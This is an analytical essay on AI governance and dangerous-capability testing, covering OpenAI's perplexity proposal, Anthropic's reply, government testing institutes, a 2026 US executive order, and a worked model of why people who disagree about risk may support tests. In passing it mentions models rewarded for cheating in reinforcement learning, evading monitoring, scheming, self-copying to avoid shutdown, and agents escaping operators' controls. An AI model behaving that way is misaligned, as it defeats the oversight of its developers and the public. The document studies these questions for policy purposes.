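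A company that proposes a measure usually already collects the data and knows how it will score. If the measure becomes an industry standard, its competitors have to adapt. But companies sometimes propose standards that would be harder on themselves. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the cut-off for regulation from 10²⁶ training operations to 10²⁵. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently, so a larger share of them fell between the two figures.

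OpenAI proposed a different measure that November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. At one quarter, it would be 4. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

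OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest model. METR then analysed the data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

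Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He argued that new and surprising abilities mainly come from better prediction, so developers might be able to use perplexity to anticipate them before knowing which abilities to test for. An ordinary dangerous-capability evaluation can't do this, because its designers have to think of the danger first.

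On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broadened this into a proposal to limit how far AI could exceed human intelligence, with limits that developers could raise as safeguards improved. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, the main question would be whether people could reliably monitor the model. They thought limits were necessary because even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation of "model IQ", a description that also fits Leicht's point about publicity.

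Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but gave three reasons why loss would make a poor limit.

The first is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, and this can make it far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally, where higher is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

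| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection was that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, and so easily stay within the limit. His third was that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. A badly designed reinforcement learning task can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic has thousands of these tasks, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company had evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

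Pachocki had already acknowledged some of perplexity's weaknesses, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, including that it misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning and that developers use different test data. Microsoft's AI chief also raised the problem of different test data, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Google DeepMind researchers cautioned that a low score does not prove a model accurate. Pachocki's proposal already allowed for other measurements, so the first objection applies mainly to using perplexity alone. The worry about gaming is more serious because it applies to any limit that includes perplexity. Once a score can stop a developer from building something, a developer that can easily adjust its own score has a reason to do so.

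Kaplan wanted developers to track loss, the abilities of fully trained models, how well models could evade monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research. He also proposed placing outside auditors in the companies and requiring a delay before a developer used a new model internally to build the next one. These measures would be harder to game, but several are less well established than perplexity, and some depend on an evaluator's judgement. The two companies agreed that they should measure progress and tie safeguards to it, but Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date for one.

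## Why governments supported testing

On 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, Britain's then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, explained why a government would want its own AI testers. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that only the companies building AI were testing it for safety, that they were also competing to build the best models fastest, and that nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework". He also said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how it could write sensible laws for something it didn't yet fully understand.

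A government that distrusts companies' tests has reason to require independent ones by law, but it also has reason to wait if it doesn't yet understand the technology. Sunak's answer was an AI Safety Institute inside the government. Its staff would examine new models, so companies would no longer be the only testers, and Parliament would not have to pass a law. If the institute did its job, ministers would also understand AI better by the time they wrote one.

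The companies kept a lot of control under this plan. Sunak said they had already trusted Britain with "privileged access" to their models, which meant they could also withdraw it. He did not announce any power to delay a release, even if a test went badly.

Sunak described losing control of AI as the most unlikely of the dangers, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He still considered the possible consequences serious enough for governments to act. He was willing to spend money on tests for a plausible danger, but he wanted to understand the danger better before he restricted anyone.

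The spending was modest. Sunak had put £100 million into a taskforce that became the institute, and said no other country had given as much to AI safety. In the same speech he promised another £100 million for using AI to find medical treatments, and cited £2.5 billion for quantum computers. An Associated Press comparison with the American institute suggests that the British institute's budget had reached roughly $80 million a year by November 2026.

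### What officials gained from testing

Without its own testers, a government has to rely on a developer's account of what a model can do. Sunak wanted testing expertise inside the state, and said he had recruited some of the most knowledgeable people in AI. Such people can be hard to keep. In April 2026, CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months.

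Governments also have security information that companies lack. A developer can measure how well its model answers questions about pathogens, but intelligence agencies know more about who is trying to build a weapon and what is holding them back. Sunak argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. In the United States, experts from across the government can join CAISI's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

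Officials can use what they learn about a model even if no law restricts the model. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Associated Press article *Trump Pulls Back AI Order over Fears It Could Slow US Technology*, Bessent wanted to make sure the banks knew the risks and could discuss how to defend themselves.

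Testing also lets a government respond quickly to public worry. A minister can announce an institute in a speech, whereas a law needs a majority and often takes years. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, although no statute required the tests or gave the centre permanent legal standing. A government can drop such arrangements as easily as it makes them. The Commerce Department announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, but the details later disappeared from its website, as Reuters noted in *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).

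Testing has also outlasted the governments that began it. In an executive order of October 2023 (available on GovInfo), President Biden wrote that making AI safe required "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". He also used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of the most capable models share their safety test results with the government. Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). The repeal ended the duty to share results, but the testing institute, which relied on companies' cooperation, remained.

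### What changed with the names

Labour kept the British institute after defeating Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024. Sunak had promised that the institute would explore every kind of risk, including "social harms like bias and misinformation". In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test for chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

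The United States used harsher language when it renamed its institute four months later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". But Tom's Hardware found that the centre's main job had hardly changed, since it still tested advanced models for national security risks. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration gave CAISI the lead on national security assessments and told regulators to explore using evaluations when they applied existing law to AI.

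Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names and kept the tests closest to national security. People worried about catastrophe could accept this because they also wanted tests for weapons and hacking. Critics concerned with discrimination had less reason to support the British institute once it stopped concentrating on bias. The new names may have made testing easier for governments to defend but lost it some potential supporters.

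The American centre was renamed for the second time after the order on official wording that Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The renaming did not interrupt the centre's work on tests such as DualChem.

### The order Trump first refused to sign

Mythos alarmed officials as well as banks, and by the spring of 2026 the Trump administration was considering a government review of the most capable models before their release. An early, unsigned draft of an executive order would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Lennett (2026) recalled in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials had likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines before anyone can sell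 them.

The draft ready for Trump's signature in May was much milder. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. Developers could choose to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before they released it to other trusted partners, and a separate clause stated that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president had just urged him to make testing of advanced models compulsory.

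On 21 May the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, relaying the Washington Post's reporting, said he had heard beforehand from Elon Musk of SpaceX and Tesla, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently left as the White House's AI and crypto "czar".

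Musk and Meta disputed this account. According to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk said he had spoken to Trump only after the president declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Several outlets agree on Sacks's role. Officials had briefed him earlier that week, and he had indicated that he could accept the order, though he wanted a shorter review. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that he began raising objections late Wednesday night and called Trump on Thursday morning without telling even his own staff.

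Sacks expected companies to treat the voluntary review as mandatory. They would fear the consequences of releasing a model without the government's clearance, so they would wait for it, and the process might delay even small updates. He also thought a later administration could use the review against companies. White House officials replied that the draft did not cover minor updates and that the order would not bind a future president. The second reply is only partly reassuring, since a future president could discard the order's limits and keep its procedures.

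Both sides appealed to competition with China. Sacks thought long reviews would slow American companies and help Chinese ones catch up, while some officials feared that without reviews China could use newly released models to attack American infrastructure. Sacks also said on his podcast that month that requiring government approval before release would solve a problem that "didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already withholding models like Mythos from the public. That was true of Mythos, but his argument relies on every developer making the same choice.

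OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. The companies disagreed partly about delay, which left room for a compromise.

Some opponents had a more basic objection. Someone in the government dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted" ("doomers" is a scornful name for people who fear an AI catastrophe). Lennett attributed the remark to Sacks, but The Decoder, citing Axios, attributed it to an unnamed official. The speaker saw even a voluntary test as part of the safety advocates' programme, and so had no interest in the common ground that testing was supposed to offer.

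Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that the objection was less to coercion than to the government having "any settled role at all". They acknowledged that the draft had drawbacks, since developers who took part would release their models later than those who didn't, and officials would help choose who got early access. But they argued that cancelling it would leave officials seeking access through private channels, with no stable rules. If a serious AI cyberattack followed, the White House would have to improvise a response under pressure, and would probably overreach.

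### What the signed order provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June, 12 days after cancelling the ceremony. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) described the text as "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The most important change cut the government's maximum access period from 90 days to 30. A legal analysis on Mondaq described this as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. The licensing clause was already in the May draft, in the same words, so the objectors did not win it by stopping the signing.

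The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a classified process for benchmarking how capable models are at hacking. The most important decision is the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and helps protect sensitive government networks, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

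A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets that description. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets, before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, so that banks, utilities and similar organisations can use the model to strengthen their defences.

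Just Security pointed out that the 30-day period precedes release to the trusted partners, who might then have privileged access indefinitely. The public could therefore wait much longer than 30 days, although news reports often described the period as a review before public release. The order also contains no criteria for choosing partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials might use this sort of power against companies in conflict with the administration.

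When a model reaches the order's threshold, the government can inspect it if the developer agrees. Reaching the threshold in an if-then commitment triggers a safeguard, but the order requires none and doesn't specify what should happen if inspectors find something alarming. Its threshold also covers only hacking, leaving out biological weapons and loss of control.

Trump's instructions to the government itself were firmer. He gave several departments 30 days to prioritise defending their computer systems, and told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Most of the order's protection comes from strengthening the systems a capable model might attack, rather than from restricting the model.

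The licensing clause states only that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It doesn't stop Congress from creating such a scheme or limit the powers that officials have under other laws, though Lennett took it to forbid one. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that an executive order cannot create a new mandatory licensing regime without a law behind it. The administration therefore gave up little by including the clause, which served mainly to reassure companies about the administration's intentions.

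Google, Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the order, and Sam Altman said it "gets the balance right". Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours limited government, doubted that it was truly voluntary. He thought such open-ended orders could let officials extend their control to other parts of AI development.

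The administration supported testing before release only if companies could refuse it. The reported mandatory draft never reached a signing ceremony, and Trump signed the voluntary version only after officials had cut the maximum review period by two-thirds. Safety advocates could count the administration as an ally on tests that inform officials, but Trump's signature was not evidence that it would accept tests with binding consequences.

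### What agencies have done since

The White House met its 1 August deadline but kept the testing framework secret. Officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). They planned to discuss it with the industry on 4 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

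Some secrecy improves tests. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models learn from widely distributed tests, so evaluators need questions the models haven't seen. That is a good reason to hide the questions, but a weaker reason to hide the threshold. De Mooy compared the framework with export controls on encryption. The US government published the key lengths that triggered those controls but kept its own methods classified. Companies could work out for themselves whether the rules applied, whereas a developer under the June order has to ask.

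De Mooy also found that reviews appeared to be taking place informally while agencies were designing the framework. Officials applied pressure, and companies probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks, and about 100 organisations received early access under unpublished criteria. This partly supports Sacks's prediction that companies would not feel free to refuse. But officials could compel a company without the voluntary framework. The government's most forceful step that summer, a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models, relied on an export control order.

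The government's civilian testers became less visible. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested, and by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. Technical work continued, and in July NIST launched a programme for testing models on data that it keeps hidden from them. In October NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government.

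On 29 September, leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal evaluations, audits by outside firms and reviews by their boards. Trump called its standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Sunak had wanted government testers because he thought companies should not police themselves. The accord includes outside auditors, but it appears to have no legal force, and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported.

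The following Sunday, Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend a role for the federal government in AI, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Around the same time, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the testing centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

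In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Outsiders have little way to tell whether the critics are right as long as the centre's assessments remain unpublished.

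## How people who disagree about the risk can agree on a test

Safety advocates, AI companies and government officials supported testing for different reasons, and none of them had to accept the others' reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a decision or practice without agreeing on why it is right.

### Agreement without shared reasons

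People can vote for the same law for different reasons. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gave the example of laws that protect endangered species. One supporter may believe people have duties to nature, another may want stable ecosystems, and another may hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

He also described how the US Sentencing Commission wrote its guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that deterred crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence of how small changes in sentences affected the amount of crime. The commission abandoned both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

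Sunstein thought such agreements suited courts especially well, because judges with different philosophies have to decide many cases quickly and keep working together. A ruling on narrow grounds also makes defeat easier to bear. The losers "lose a decision, but not the world", since the court hasn't rejected their deeper beliefs and they may win next time. Similarly, a company can accept a test without conceding that its model might cause a catastrophe, and a safety advocate can accept one without conceding that the model is probably safe.

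People can agree on something abstract or on something particular. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) gives freedom of speech as an example of an abstract formula that people accept while disagreeing about much else. Legislators have often created regulatory agencies this way. They agree that rules must be "feasible" or must leave "a margin of safety", and others later work out what that means.

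In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, 98% of respondents agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should test for dangerous capabilities, and nobody disagreed. A more particular rule, such as a ban on releasing any model that scores above 80% on a certain chemistry test, would probably have divided them. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes people who disagree about an abstraction and find agreement by moving to something more particular. Supporters of AI testing have tended to do the opposite, agreeing on the general idea and disagreeing about the particulars.

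Agreement doesn't make a practice good. Sunstein noted that the Sentencing Commission's averages might have preserved the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges. A threshold that everyone accepts because companies already use it could have the same problem.

### From law to AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI. They worried about a split between scholars who studied present problems, such as biased algorithms, and those who studied the dangers of much more capable AI. If the two groups quarrelled in public, policymakers might treat both as interest groups and listen to neither. Stix and Maas thought nanotechnology researchers had missed an opportunity this way in the early 2000s. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few shared policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972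 treaty limiting those systems.

Stix and Maas thought an incompletely theorized agreement made sense when people shared an urgent practical problem but were unlikely to resolve their disagreement soon. Sunstein had written mainly about conflicting values, but they also included disputes that arise from scientific uncertainty. Their broader version suits AI risk better, because much of that dispute is about what will happen.

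The disagreement has been hard to resolve. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project in which 11 people who were sceptical about the risk and 11 who were concerned spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with one another. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so a typical group might have moved more. But these participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

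Stix and Maas acknowledged several weaknesses in their proposal. People who haven't discussed why they agree may not know when their agreement will end. They may also stop a conversation that would have led them to a better policy. The approach also assumes that AI problems are urgent, which some people dispute, including those who want to wait for evidence before passing laws.

Stix and Maas warned that a vague agreement, such as one that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", would not specify what developers should do and could hide disagreements that people still needed to resolve. They therefore wanted such agreements to stay close to specific policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. Support for testing is also vague unless people have agreed on what happens after the test.

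### An illustrative example

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much people can disagree about a danger and still want the same test.

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is dangerous with probability *p*. Releasing a dangerous model causes society a loss of 1,000 units, and releasing a safe one causes no loss. Restricting the model loses 50 units of benefits, whether or not it is dangerous. Running a test adds a loss of 1 unit. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Everyone accepts these figures and disagrees only about *p*.

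Real disputes are messier, but this simplification has some support. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compared the arguments of an optimist and a pessimist about AI and found that both considered human extinction unacceptable and mostly agreed about current facts. They disagreed about whether developers could keep AI safe by improving its guardrails along the way. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) similarly suggests that people focused on present harms and people focused on future AI differ mainly in how likely they think AI is to escape human control. It also warns that there are more than two camps.

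Without a test, the expected loss is 1,000*p* if the developer releases the model, and the loss is 50 if the government restricts it.

If the test result is binding, the government restricts the model when the test flags it and allows its release otherwise. The test has an 80% chance of flagging a dangerous model, for a loss of 50, and a 20% chance of missing it, for a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss is 240. It has a 10% chance of flagging a safe model, also for a loss of 50, so the expected loss is 5. Adding 1 for the test itself gives an overall expected loss of 1 + 240*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 6 + 235*p*.

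If the test has no consequences, the developer releases the model whatever the result, and the expected loss is 1 + 1,000*p*.

| Policy | Expected loss | Strong sceptic (*p* = 0.1%) | Moderate sceptic (*p* = 2%) | Worried person (*p* = 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | 1,000*p* | 1 | 20 | 300 |
| Restriction without a test | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Binding test | 6 + 235*p* | 6.2 | 10.7 | 76.5 |
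| Test without consequences | 1 + 1,000*p* | 2 | 21 | 301 |

The moderate sceptic likes the binding test best, because it cuts the expected loss from free release almost in half. The worried person would rather restrict the model straight away, but if that is politically impossible, the binding test is far better than free release. Karnofsky came to campaign for conditional limits for roughly this reason, though he would have preferred a worldwide pause.

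The strong sceptic prefers free release because, to someone almost sure that the model is safe, a binding test mostly creates a risk of false alarms. If there has to be a test, the strong sceptic wants one without consequences, which adds only 1 unit of loss compared with free release, while the binding test adds about 5.

More people therefore support testing as its consequences weaken, because those who most dislike restrictions have less reason to object. Lutnick's wish for a place to check models without regulating them fits this pattern. But the worried person gains nothing from the change, since a test without consequences is the worst policy in the last column, slightly worse than no test at all.

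Everyone in the table would do slightly better with free release than with a test that has no consequences. People may support such a test anyway because they expect the result to change somebody's mind. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves that if two people disagree about whether something is true but agree on how accurate a test is, each expects the result, on average, to move the other towards their own view. Each also expects a more informative test to move the other further.

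In the example, a flag would raise the moderate sceptic's estimate from 2% to 14%, and a pass would lower it to about 0.5%. The worried person puts the chance of a flag at 31%, so they expect the moderate sceptic's estimate to rise to 4.7% on average. The moderate sceptic puts the chance of a flag at only 11%, and expects the worried person's estimate to fall from 30% to about 17% on average. Each can therefore sincerely campaign for the test as a way to persuade the other.

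### Where agreement fails

The binding test is the best of the four policies for anyone who puts *p* between about 0.8% and 18.7%. Below that range, the burdens of the test and its false alarms outweigh the harm it prevents. Above it, the risk that a dangerous model will pass the test is large enough that restriction is better.

Considering what each person would do after seeing the result helps explain these limits. With these costs, restricting the model is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 5%. A flag raises the strong sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to just 0.8%, so they would still release the model. A pass lowers the worried person's estimate from 30% to 8.7%, so they would still restrict it. Only the moderate sceptic's decision would depend on the result.

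Fewer people would support a worse test. If it catches only 50% of dangerous models, the expected loss from a binding test rises to 6 + 520*p*, and the test is best only for people who put *p* between 1.25% and 8.5%, an upper limit less than half the original. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of danger would support the original test but prefer restriction to the weaker one. People who want agreement on testing therefore have a reason to fund better tests.

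Timing also matters. Suppose testers start only after release, and a fifth of the harm from a dangerous model happens before they have a result. The total loss when they catch a dangerous model is then 250, with 200 from the harm already done and 50 from the restriction. With the original 80% detection rate, the expected loss becomes 6 + 395*p*, and the upper limit falls from 18.7% to about 11%. The lower limit rises only slightly, to about 1%, so late testing mainly loses the support of people who think the risk is high.

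### What the example leaves out

A government can lift a restriction after a year, but it can't recall downloaded weights or undo an extinction. The example assigns no value to keeping the choice open, and it treats the worst outcome as only 20 times as bad as a restriction. If the harm from releasing a dangerous model were set at 100,000 instead of 1,000, even the strong sceptic would want the binding test, and the moderate sceptic would want to restrict the model without waiting for a result. A small difference in how people imagine the worst case can affect their choice more than a large difference in *p*.

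People may also disagree about how much harm a restriction would do. Suppose the moderate sceptic thinks it would help China catch up, and puts the loss at 200. The binding test would then have an expected loss of 27.8, compared with 20 for free release, so the sceptic, who had been the test's most enthusiastic supporter, would prefer free release. A high estimate of the harm from restriction may explain some people's objections to Trump's order better than a low estimate of the danger does.

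The example also ignores strategic behaviour by developers and models, such as a developer refusing a voluntary test. Kartik and colleagues modelled a seller who knows more than buyers about a product's quality and can pay for a public test. They found that sellers are less likely to choose the test when it is more informative. Buyers assume that sellers who volunteer have good products, which benefits the volunteers with the weakest products, and an accurate test removes much of that benefit. If AI developers behave similarly, improving a voluntary test could lead some of the developers whose models most need testing to refuse it.

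A worried person might also accept a test without consequences in the hope of making it binding later, and a strong sceptic might oppose it for fear that this would happen. Sacks similarly feared that companies would come to treat a voluntary review as mandatory.

Finally, the imaginary test has a clear result, but real results often show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high.

### The rabbit-duck problem

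The people in the example also agree on how accurate the test is, but in practice people often disagree about this. Leicht called this a "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing in which some people see a rabbit and others a duck. An evaluator typically reports that a model did something alarming under certain conditions. People who were already worried focus on what the model did, while others focus on the conditions and object that the testers prompted it to misbehave.

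Leicht thought both readings were often too simple. A model may gain a dangerous capability merely by getting better at everything, and its propensity, or how easily users can reach the capability, may matter more. But people outside laboratories also prompt models to misbehave. If a single bad prompt can make a model scheme dangerously, its developer presumably shouldn't release it widely.

In the illustrative example, suppose the moderate sceptic decides that the test is so contrived that it would flag 60% of safe models, not 10%. A flag would then raise the sceptic's estimate from 2% to only 2.6%, instead of 14%. That is below the 5% needed to justify a restriction, so the sceptic would release a model that they would otherwise have restricted. The theorem about persuasion would also no longer apply, because it assumes that both people agree on how the test works.

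A steady supply of test results may not lead everyone to agree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that people who are even slightly unsure what the evidence means can still disagree substantially after seeing an unlimited amount of it, though this doesn't always happen.

In the forecasting project, Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups considered dangerous-capability evaluations relevant. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. One of the most informative questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet the organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The median sceptic said such a finding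 would raise their estimate of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's 25%. These forecasts date from 2023 and concern the whole century, so they can't be used as *p* in the example, which is about a single model.

A similar problem arose with tests of whether AI could automate AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reported some progress in measuring this ability but "significant disagreement" about what the measurements implied. Some people expected automated research to transform the economy, while others doubted it would. METR helped run a small survey of forecasters to find out where they disagreed most.

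People who disagree about what a result means find it hard to agree on a threshold. Leicht imagined people trying to decide how much scheming should keep a model off the internet. Safety advocates would say a model had reached the threshold once testers got it to scheme, and critics of regulation would dismiss the same result as a toy example. The Sentencing Commission could avoid its members' disagreements by using average past sentences, but no comparable record exists of decisions about dangerous AI models.

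Leicht suggested giving more prominence to tests that are harder to dismiss. To assess whether a model might escape control, evaluators could measure how often it misbehaves without encouragement. To assess misuse, they could explain how much harm the model's help would add in a realistic attack. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, so they can compare and review one another's evidence. People who agree on a method before seeing the result will find it harder to blame the method afterwards.

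*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes two more ambitious responses. Luca Righetti wants researchers to develop tests whose results would unambiguously persuade policymakers and the public that a model was dangerous enough to justify steps such as pausing development. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", so an ambiguous result would count against release. Righetti's approach depends on finding a test that even sceptics would accept. Miotti and Wasil's approach could work without such a test, but sceptics would first have to accept a burden of proof that they have good reason to resist.

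## The case that demanding evidence first delays protection

If people can't agree on which test result would prove a model dangerous, lawmakers who wait for proof may never pass a law. Critics of evidence-first policy think other industries have exploited such disagreement. Some also object that testing lets developers continue until outsiders find a danger, and that each time a model is released as usual after an alarming result, the next alarming result becomes easier to ignore.

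### Earlier arguments for waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) prints three passages with the names and subjects removed, and invites readers to guess which is about AI. One is from 1965, when a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from 1990, when Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The AI passage is from 2024, when Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that current evidence did not justify the precautions in California's SB 1047.

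Casper and colleagues think industries facing regulation have often funded research that casts doubt on the danger, then told the public that there isn't enough evidence to act. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign, later turned against it and wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The resemblance between the quotations proves little by itself, because anyone who wants to wait, for good or bad reasons, will say that the evidence is thin. The 1965 testimony looks bad today mainly because good evidence already existed. Researchers could count the deaths among smokers, and the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The catastrophic AI harms in dispute are mostly forecasts, so a sceptic who asks for evidence of them isn't necessarily denying any that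 exists. AI agents caused real trouble in the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, but it was far from a catastrophe.

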